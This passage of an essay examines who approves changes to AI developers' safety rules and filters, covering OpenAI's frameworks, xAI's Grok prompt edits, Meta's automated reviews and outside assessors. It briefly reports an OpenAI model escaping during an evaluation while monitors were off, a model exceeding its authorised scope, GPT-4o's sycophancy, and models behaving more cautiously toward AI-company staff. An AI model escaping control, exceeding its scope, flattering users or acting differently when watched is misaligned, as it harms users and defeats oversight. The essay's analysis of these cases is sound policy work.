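An internal safety owner applies rules that others may be able to rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to restrain leadership, but leadership can amend it after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, unless the board intervenes.

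Section 7.1 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a more formal procedure. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose updates. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

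The section headed "Update and approval process" doesn't say who approves updates or who decides whether an update is material. "For oversight" could mean that the committee discusses a draft and can reject it, or that it receives a finished text. Since an update can be published up to 30 days after it is made, outsiders may learn of a weaker rule only once it is in force.

The committee may have a stronger right than the phrase "for oversight" suggests. Under the 2025 undertakings, it should have the right to approve actions relating to safety and security, and amending a safety framework looks like one. A weaker phrase in a company document would probably not cancel a right the committee holds by contract. But the memorandum also lists company decisions that need the nonprofit's prior written consent, such as changing the company's mission or corporate governance guidelines, and changing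 the two safety frameworks is not among them. The attorney general gets advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, but not specifically of changes to a risk threshold. OpenAI could settle the question of approval by replacing "for oversight" with "for approval".

It matters which of the two documents contains a rule. Not For Private Gain points out that breaking the *Frontier Governance Framework* can bring penalties under California's frontier AI law, while some of the strictest commitments appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*. These include commitments to stop development when a model reaches a critical level of capability and to have the Safety Advisory Group judge whether safeguards are sufficient. When OpenAI published the newer document in May 2026, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Critics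 fear that the company will treat the legal minimum as the standard and let the rest lapse.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, saying the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The existing version required OpenAI to halt development of any model with critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level under the existing framework. By then, according to Not For Private Gain, the company had restarted its largest training run.

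OpenAI can answer that it did specify stronger safeguards for Astra, that it paused some work while it developed them, and that the framework doesn't require safeguards to be published in the framework itself. Its critics object that it chose the safeguards when it already had a model that needed them, instead of meeting a standard set in advance. The objection has force even if every safeguard was good, because when the same leaders write the standard and decide whether a model meets it, under pressure to resume work, an outsider can't easily tell whether the standard influenced the decision.

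The April 2025 version appears to have remained in force through the autumn. OpenAI's new framework for training runs was still unfinished in late September, and on 18 November OpenAI described a decision process with the same two bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. To find out who approves a change at OpenAI, readers must therefore rely on a document that OpenAI has said needs replacing, and that still describes the committee as part of the board of a company that has since been reorganised.

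Anthropic's procedure in 2025 had a clearer final step. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. This gave the right to approve changes to people other than those who proposed them. But it has not made the rules stable, and Anthropic has had nine versions in under three years. A board that mostly hears management's side may approve nearly everything management proposes.

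### What written governance is worth

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in other dangerous industries. It scored each framework against 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

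So even the highest-scoring company could have improved a good deal by copying its competitors. But the scores are based on what companies write down, so a company with a well-described committee that never meets would score better than one with a cautious chief executive and no written procedure. The scores are more useful for finding missing rules than for predicting whether a safety officer will prevail in a dispute just before a launch.

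*Internal audit* is one way to check whether people follow the written rules. An internal audit team belongs to the company but reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. It could pick 50 classifier changes at random from the past six months' log and check whether each went through the review the policy required. It could also count how often leadership overruled the safety staff, and read the reasons. In the invented example above, such a team would discover the 60 harmful changes that never reached the advisory group, if somebody had logged them.

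If the audit team also approved changes, it would have to audit its own approvals, however well informed and fairly independent it is. Suppose it approves a laxer biological filter in March, and that change turns up in its September audit sample. If the approval was a mistake, the team would have to report its own error to the board that judges its work. It would also be reviewing the change using the same assumptions that misled it in March. Splitting the team into approvers and auditors would solve this, but the approvers would then be another internal safety owner and no longer part of the audit.

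OpenAI already has a milder version of this problem. The company must assess its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year, based on factors that its legal department considers. The legal department also runs the process for amending the framework, so it is partly assessing rules it helped to write. An audit team reporting to the Safety and Security Committee could do that assessment more independently. It would also give the part-time committee a source of information other than the managers it oversees.

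### The case for an internal approver

The people who run a developer's safeguards are likely to know them better than any outsider. They have read the failed jailbreaks, know which classifier was built in a hurry, and can inspect unreleased models. They can also review changes faster. Even with twenty changes in a week, an internal reviewer can look at each on the day it comes up, while an outside body may first need a contract, secure access and an explanation of how the system works. Internal review also lowers the risk of leaks because fewer people see the evidence, which in biology and cybersecurity may include working instructions for an attack.

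The Hugging Face breach shows that these advantages are not enough. OpenAI's staff noticed the suspicious activity weeks before the attack and had the access needed to stop the evaluation, but judged that they didn't need to. The monitors that might have caught the agents were not running on the model that escaped. In Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A more independent approver could have made the same mistake, since independence mainly helps when someone inside sees the danger and has to persuade people who would prefer to carry on.

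Whether an internal safety owner can win a dispute depends largely on whom it reports to, who sets its budget, who can dismiss it, and whether its refusal is binding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does poorly on all four. Leadership appoints its members and chair for terms of only a year, so someone who objects to a launch may need the same executives to renew the appointment a few months later. Leadership also decides what resources the safety work gets, and it can proceed against the group's advice or without it.

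The company could change each of these and still make the decision internally. The board committee could set the group's budget, appoint its members for several years, and be the only body able to remove them early. The group's objection to loosening a safety setting could stand unless the chief executive overruled it in writing and told the committee before the change took effect. The chief executive could still overrule the group in a real emergency, but the committee could reverse that decision.

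Seniority also gives a safety owner some protection, but it can come with a conflict of interest. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is much harder to intimidate or dismiss than an ordinary employee. But he also has an unusually large stake in the company's success, and as chief science officer he helps lead the research he has to check. A mid-level safety manager would have less to gain from a launch but would find it harder to say no.

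### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

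In both accounts, senior staff lead the work on separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether these staff still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had an overall view of the work. That would be a serious loss, because a model's cyber skills can affect how well its biological safeguards hold. According to OpenAI, Jain has that overall view.

A single head of safety could be a stronger internal safety owner than a separate team, because she can speak for the whole field in a dispute with the product side. That depends on the four conditions, and OpenAI's statement addresses only part of the first. It identifies who the subject leaders report to, but not who Jain reports to, whether her budget is protected, who could remove her, or whether she can stop a launch. Breaking up a safety team need not end its influence if its members keep their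 authority when they move, and a team can also lose influence while keeping its name.

The dispute also shows how freely a developer can rearrange its safety staff. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lets the head of preparedness, among others, propose changes to it. If a reorganisation abolished that post, one way of strengthening the rules would disappear without anyone amending the framework. The California undertakings require notice of changes to the board committee's authority, but not of changes to the teams whose evidence the committee relies on. An attorney general who wanted to protect the committee's power to stop a release might therefore ask for notice of those changes too.

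### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal safety work can affect a launch. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, and OpenAI's own testing gave it the reason to do so.

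But the public accounts leave out who made the decision. The chief executive may have accepted the Safety Advisory Group's advice against release. The board committee may have used its power to halt the launch, or leadership may have decided before either body took a formal position. If the chief executive simply accepted good advice, the outcome depended on his judgement, and the next decision could go differently under another chief executive or for a more profitable model. If the committee stopped a launch that leadership wanted, it showed that it could use its approval right against leadership's wishes.

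The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face breach, while regulators and the press were watching the company closely, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles changes that attract no attention. OpenAI could make its internal approvals easier to judge by publishing, for each major decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether leadership followed it and whether the committee intervened. It could publish this some months later and leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

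## What release owners should and should not approve

Delaying a model or keeping a filter strict has drawbacks too, and the release owner is usually the first person inside the company to see them. Customers complain to the product team when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, and the team can tell from usage records where people give up. Safety staff who decide without this knowledge can make a product worse without making anyone safer. That is a good reason to require the release owner's signature on changes to safety settings. But the signature shouldn't be enough on its own, because the release owner sees much less of the misuse the settings exist to prevent.

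### What wrongful refusals cost

The number of wrongful refusals is a poor measure of the harm they do. Suppose a biology filter wrongly blocks 10,000 questions a day. In 8,000 cases, the user rephrases the question and loses a minute. In 1,900, the user looks elsewhere and loses half an hour. The last 100 are automated requests from a company that sells software to hospitals, and each refusal delays a batch of laboratory reports, which staff then spend 20 hours processing by hand. The daily total is about 3,080 hours (133 + 950 + 2,000), and 65% of that lost time comes from the 1% of refusals that affect the hospital software.

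Someone who saw only the filter's error rate might ask for a looser threshold. If that halved all three kinds of refusal, it would save about 1,540 hours a day but let more dangerous questions through. A product manager who knew about the hospital software could suggest moving that customer to a separate access tier. This would save 2,000 hours and leave the filter unchanged for everyone else, though the developer would have to check the customer's security first.

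Tightening a safety setting can also suddenly break a customer's product. The release owner probably knows which customers depend on the old behaviour and need a warning.

The release owner's evidence is one-sided, however. People the filter wrongly blocks complain, while those who get dangerous help have good reason to keep quiet. The eventual victims may never learn that a model was involved. A release owner could read every complaint and still have almost no idea how many dangerous requests the filter misses.

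### What the signature should cover

To approve a looser biology filter, the release owner could sign a statement that the current filter refuses legitimate requests, that this causes significant problems, that no narrower change would fix them, and that the team can quickly restore the old setting. The statement should also name the person who will monitor the product after the change, so that investigators know whom to question if something goes wrong.

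The release owner shouldn't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the product team mostly lacks the evidence about misuse needed to judge it and feels the company's gain from a launch more directly than anyone else. The release owner also shouldn't decide whether a change needs a safety review, or be able to delay an urgent tightening of the safety settings.

A release owner will probably sign nearly everything, so the signature is unlikely to stop many harmful changes. Its main uses are to bring in knowledge about customers and to make sure that the person responsible for a product knows when another team is changing it. Stopping harmful changes requires a second signature from someone who can refuse even when the product evidence looks good.

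### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the product evidence looked good. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Someone approving each change separately could easily have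 missed this.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- In hands-on testing, some experts said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
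- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, though staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The testers were uneasy but the results were favourable, and OpenAI launched because users had responded well. OpenAI writes only that "we" decided, without naming a person or team, so its account doesn't establish that a release owner overruled a safety owner.

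The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them. The testers' discomfort was less precise evidence, but it depended less on what the model had been trained to maximize.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems in the model's behavior, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the full repair was finished after about five.

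OpenAI then promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for some updates, and clearer notes about small changes. The new reasons for blocking a launch address the mistake directly, but OpenAI didn't say who would apply them. A product manager who wants to launch may weigh a comment that a model seems "slightly off" very differently from someone responsible for safety.

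### Two failures at xAI

The GPT-4o update at least went through a review, but in May 2025 an xAI employee avoided review when editing the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot. The edit instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed what it called an "unauthorized modification". Grok seemed normal the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, but xAI didn't disclose who had made the edit or how.

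Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports an earlier case. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed that on an employee's unapproved edit too.

After the May failure, xAI admitted that the employee had bypassed its code review. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers. Only the extra checks could have stopped the May edit, since publication and monitoring mainly help people notice a bad change sooner.

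The next failure came less than two months later. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how xAI changed its published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The new instructions also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Grok then began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies.

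xAI blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated code that fed into the chatbot, and the update brought back some old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. Staff ran experiments on the instructions and identified three as the main causes. One encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct, another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they led Grok to echo extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

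The explanation doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed the update. A colleague may have checked it as ordinary code without realising it would change what Grok was told to do. That would be a different failure from the one in May, when the employee knowingly edited the prompt.

### Whether xAI's promised controls held

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison reports that he looked for one of the blamed instructions, a line about offending people, in the prompts xAI had published and didn't find it. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested publishing them automatically whenever they took effect.

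xAI did publish some later changes. Willison (2025) links to the edits it made in mid-July to stop Grok from searching for Musk's opinions when someone asked for its own. Instructions against misuse that xAI apparently added in late August became public only later, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly and found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But by April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat systems. Either xAI had stopped or he didn't count it.

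xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, but with gaps. It is much harder to tell whether it kept its more important promise, that nobody could edit a prompt without review. A published prompt doesn't show who approved it, and even a complete archive could include edits that one employee made alone.

Reports about the rest of the company give some reason for doubt. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites former employees who say xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. In December xAI built its image editor into X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared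 to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and neither he nor xAI answered the reporters' detailed questions.

Musk had been promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Grok's daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. A release owner judged on usage time and downloads would have considered this a success.

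A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued the company. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned safety presentation (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If a court accepts this claim, it would suggest that an additional reviewer at xAI would have done little without job protection.

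### Meta's automated risk review

Meta chose to change its review process openly, at least inside the company. Its products reach billions of people, and until 2025 human assessors had to approve product updates before release. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents, obtained by the reporters, that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and, in most cases, instantly receive a decision listing the risks and the required safeguards. The team itself would then confirm that it had added them. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The product team would decide when to ask for a human review.

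Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles anything the rules flag or don't cover. He confirmed that the process includes the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said it would initially cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

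The two accounts are mostly compatible. A person who writes a rule for deleting user data has made a real decision, and software may apply that rule more consistently than a tired reviewer would. But the rule covers only the dangers its author foresaw, and it depends on answers from the team that wants to launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, so a questionnaire there might well have had no question about it.

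Auditing helps, but a small audit can miss many mistakes. Suppose a company reviews 20,000 changes a year and automates 18,000 of those reviews. If the automated reviews wrongly clear 1% of changes, that makes 180 mistakes a year. Auditors who check 200 of the automated decisions at random would find two of these mistakes on average, and would have about a 13% chance of finding none. They would do better to concentrate on sensitive areas such as AI safety and children.

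Meta carried on with the plan. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, attributed the cuts to automation. By March 2026, according to Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), AI was doing a first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and worked on the hardest cases. Protti says the results were better but gives no figures for risks missed, and he has an interest in the programme's success.

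*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that a related Meta system for reviewing code changes reviewed more than 535,000 of them and put more than 331,000 into use. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But the system selects changes that look safe, so its record would look good even if its review added nothing. A code fault that crashes a service is also much easier to notice than a feature that slowly harms teenagers.

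The code system has its own safety setting, the risk score above which a change doesn't qualify. When Meta relaxed that limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the share of changes the system approved rose to about 60%. One such decision removes human review from a very large number of later changes, so a product team that gains from faster launches shouldn't make it alone.

### Which failures another approver could have prevented

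Another approver could have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but only by giving weight to the testers' unease. A safety owner who relied on the automated tests would probably have approved it too. Someone with the power to refuse on qualitative grounds could have asked for a week to write a test for flattery. The release owner would then have had to explain what harm the delay would do, and delaying a change to a chatbot's personality would probably have done little.

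Another approver would not have stopped the May edit to Grok, because the employee who bypassed the review could have bypassed a second one. xAI needed software that blocked unapproved prompts. It probably needed the same block to prevent the July failure, since reviewers can't object to old instructions if they don't know an update will restore them. Staff had already warned about Grok's image editor, so someone with a veto might have stopped it, though perhaps not against Musk's wishes.

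The effect of Meta's plan on safety is less certain because the plan is a process rather than an accident. As at OpenAI, even good reviewers can't stop a change they never see, so someone outside the product team should decide which launches need human review.

### Making approval a technical requirement

To stop edits like the one in May, a developer can have its servers check for approval before they use a prompt:

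1. An engineer proposes a new text, and a different person approves it with a personal digital key.
2. The software stores a *fingerprint* of the approved text, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. When a conversation begins, the servers compute the fingerprint of the prompt they are about to use and look for it on the approved list.
4. If it isn't there, they use the last approved prompt and alert the staff on duty.

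Falling back on the last approved prompt keeps the product running, which makes the check easier for a release owner to accept.

The check has to happen where instructions reach the model. If xAI had checked only the file containing Grok's main prompt, it could have missed the instructions that came back through other code in July. The servers should reject any instruction without an approved fingerprint, whichever program supplied it. Meta uses a similar design for privacy. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls placed where software accesses data, since a privacy requirement must hold as data moves through many systems.

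Developers can protect filter thresholds and access tiers in the same way. They could set their servers to block public access to a newly trained model unless there is a signed record of its launch review. Meta could set its launch software to block a feature until someone outside the product team has decided whether it needs human review.

Whoever maintains the list of approved fingerprints could still add a text without permission. Requiring two people to change the list, and keeping a log that neither can edit, would make this much harder. The company also needs an approver on call at night and at weekends. OpenAI made its first repair to GPT-4o late on a Sunday, and waiting until Monday for approval would have prolonged the harm.

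## Outside assessors as approvers

A developer's own reviewers know the system well but have reasons to approve changes to it. Outside assessors usually have little to gain from a launch and don't risk a promotion by opposing one, but they see only what the developer shows them. An assessor with its own evidence can catch mistakes that everyone inside the company has made. So far, developers have asked assessors for findings but kept the decision for themselves.

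### Four roles for an assessor

Suppose a developer wants to relax its biology filter so that it catches 85 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 95. An outside assessor could have any of four roles, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- *Advising.* The assessor tests the new filter and tells the developer what it found. The developer can ignore the advice, and nobody else need hear of it.
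- *Publishing a finding.* The assessor tells the public that the new filter misses three times as many dangerous requests as the old one. The developer can still go ahead, but its customers and regulators will know.
- *Certifying a claim.* The developer makes a specific claim, for example that the filter catches at least 90% of dangerous requests, and the assessor signs it or declines to. Declining has an effect only if somebody, such as an insurer or a government buyer, insists on the certificate.
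- *Holding a veto.* The change can't take effect until the assessor consents. Only this role is an approval right.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. That puts the assessments somewhere between advice and certification.

An assessor can certify that a filter catches 85% of dangerous requests without deciding whether 85% is enough. An assessor with a veto over changes has to decide that too, which means weighing the time scientists lose when the filter blocks them against a small chance of catastrophe. Assessors are good at measuring, but nobody has chosen them to make that trade-off for the public. As with internal audit, a developer that gave one assessor a veto would need a different one to audit the results.

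### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
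2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also leaves open who counts as independent, what the auditor should test, and whether anyone publishes the results.

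The words "as intended" seriously limit audits of changes to safety settings, because the developer decides what it intends. If a developer chose to let its biology filter miss 15% of dangerous requests, and the filter then missed 15%, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. The auditor would catch a broken filter, or one that an employee had switched off without permission, but might have no reason to object if the developer deliberately loosened the filter.

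The accord doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. A board could adopt its own rule that safety settings can't be loosened while an auditor objects to the change. The auditor would then have something close to a veto, although the board could withdraw it at any time.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the agreements would also support its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi compiled the terms from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

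| Assessor | What it examines | Size or length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement | Findings, after redactions |
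| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No fixed length announced | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's work comes closest to certifying claims. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

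OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It can publish what an OpenAI employee told it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

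These terms are better than those of a summer trial. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An assessor with a veto could have insisted on checking the fixes first.

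### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators access comparable to that of his company's own risk teams, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

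Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of this information comes from the assessors' own announcements.

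OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but the access still isn't "employee-like", because an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission. The second assessment, planned for early 2027, will be a better test of whether OpenAI is moving towards the pledge, because OpenAI and Transluce intend it to cover how test results influence decisions to release models.

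Even with full access to the agreed subjects, the assessors would miss most changes to safety settings. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If an engineer relaxed a filter for ChatGPT's users in December, the assessors would therefore be unlikely to review the change.

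### Assurance levels

An outside assessor's approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

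OpenAI's agreements promise assessors some unusually sensitive material, but they cover subjects too narrow to provide the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, and these organizations would gain work if developers adopted its proposals. But the proposals would also place new burdens on assessors, including audits by a body that could withdraw their accreditation.

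Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the system. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, a certificate for a biology filter could name the model, the threshold and the system prompt. A developer that relaxed the threshold would lose its certificate until an assessor had tested the new setting.

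Such a certificate could restrain a developer without giving anyone a veto, if the developer needed the certificate and the assessor found out about the change. For fast-changing settings, the paper recommends continuous automated monitoring, which would reveal a change even if no employee reported it.

### What an assessor would need to see

Before approving the looser biology filter, an assessor would need to run its own tests. Suppose the filter catches 85% of dangerous requests. If the assessor tries 20 requests, there is about an 18% chance that the filter will catch at least 19 of them and look as good as the old one. With 200 requests, the chance that it catches 95% or more is tiny. But the assessor would learn very little from even 200 requests if the developer had picked them from the examples it used to train the filter.

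The assessor would also need access to the model without its filter, to learn what someone whose request got past it could obtain. To judge the benefits of a change, it would need figures on whom the current filter wrongly blocks. The release owner has those figures and an interest in how they look, so the assessor should be able to check a sample.

Outside assessors would need more than documents. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He says that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. An engineer can tell an auditor in five minutes which test nobody trusts.

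Finally, the assessor would need proof that users would get the version it tested. For a filter, the fingerprint check that can block unapproved system prompts could provide that proof. The assessor should also test the product through ordinary customer accounts, because a model may respond differently to different people. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An assessor who worked only through an employee's account might think a model safer than it is for the public.

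### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The experiment tested whether changing how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked could make them more honest.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors were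 not taking all of them.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers put half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
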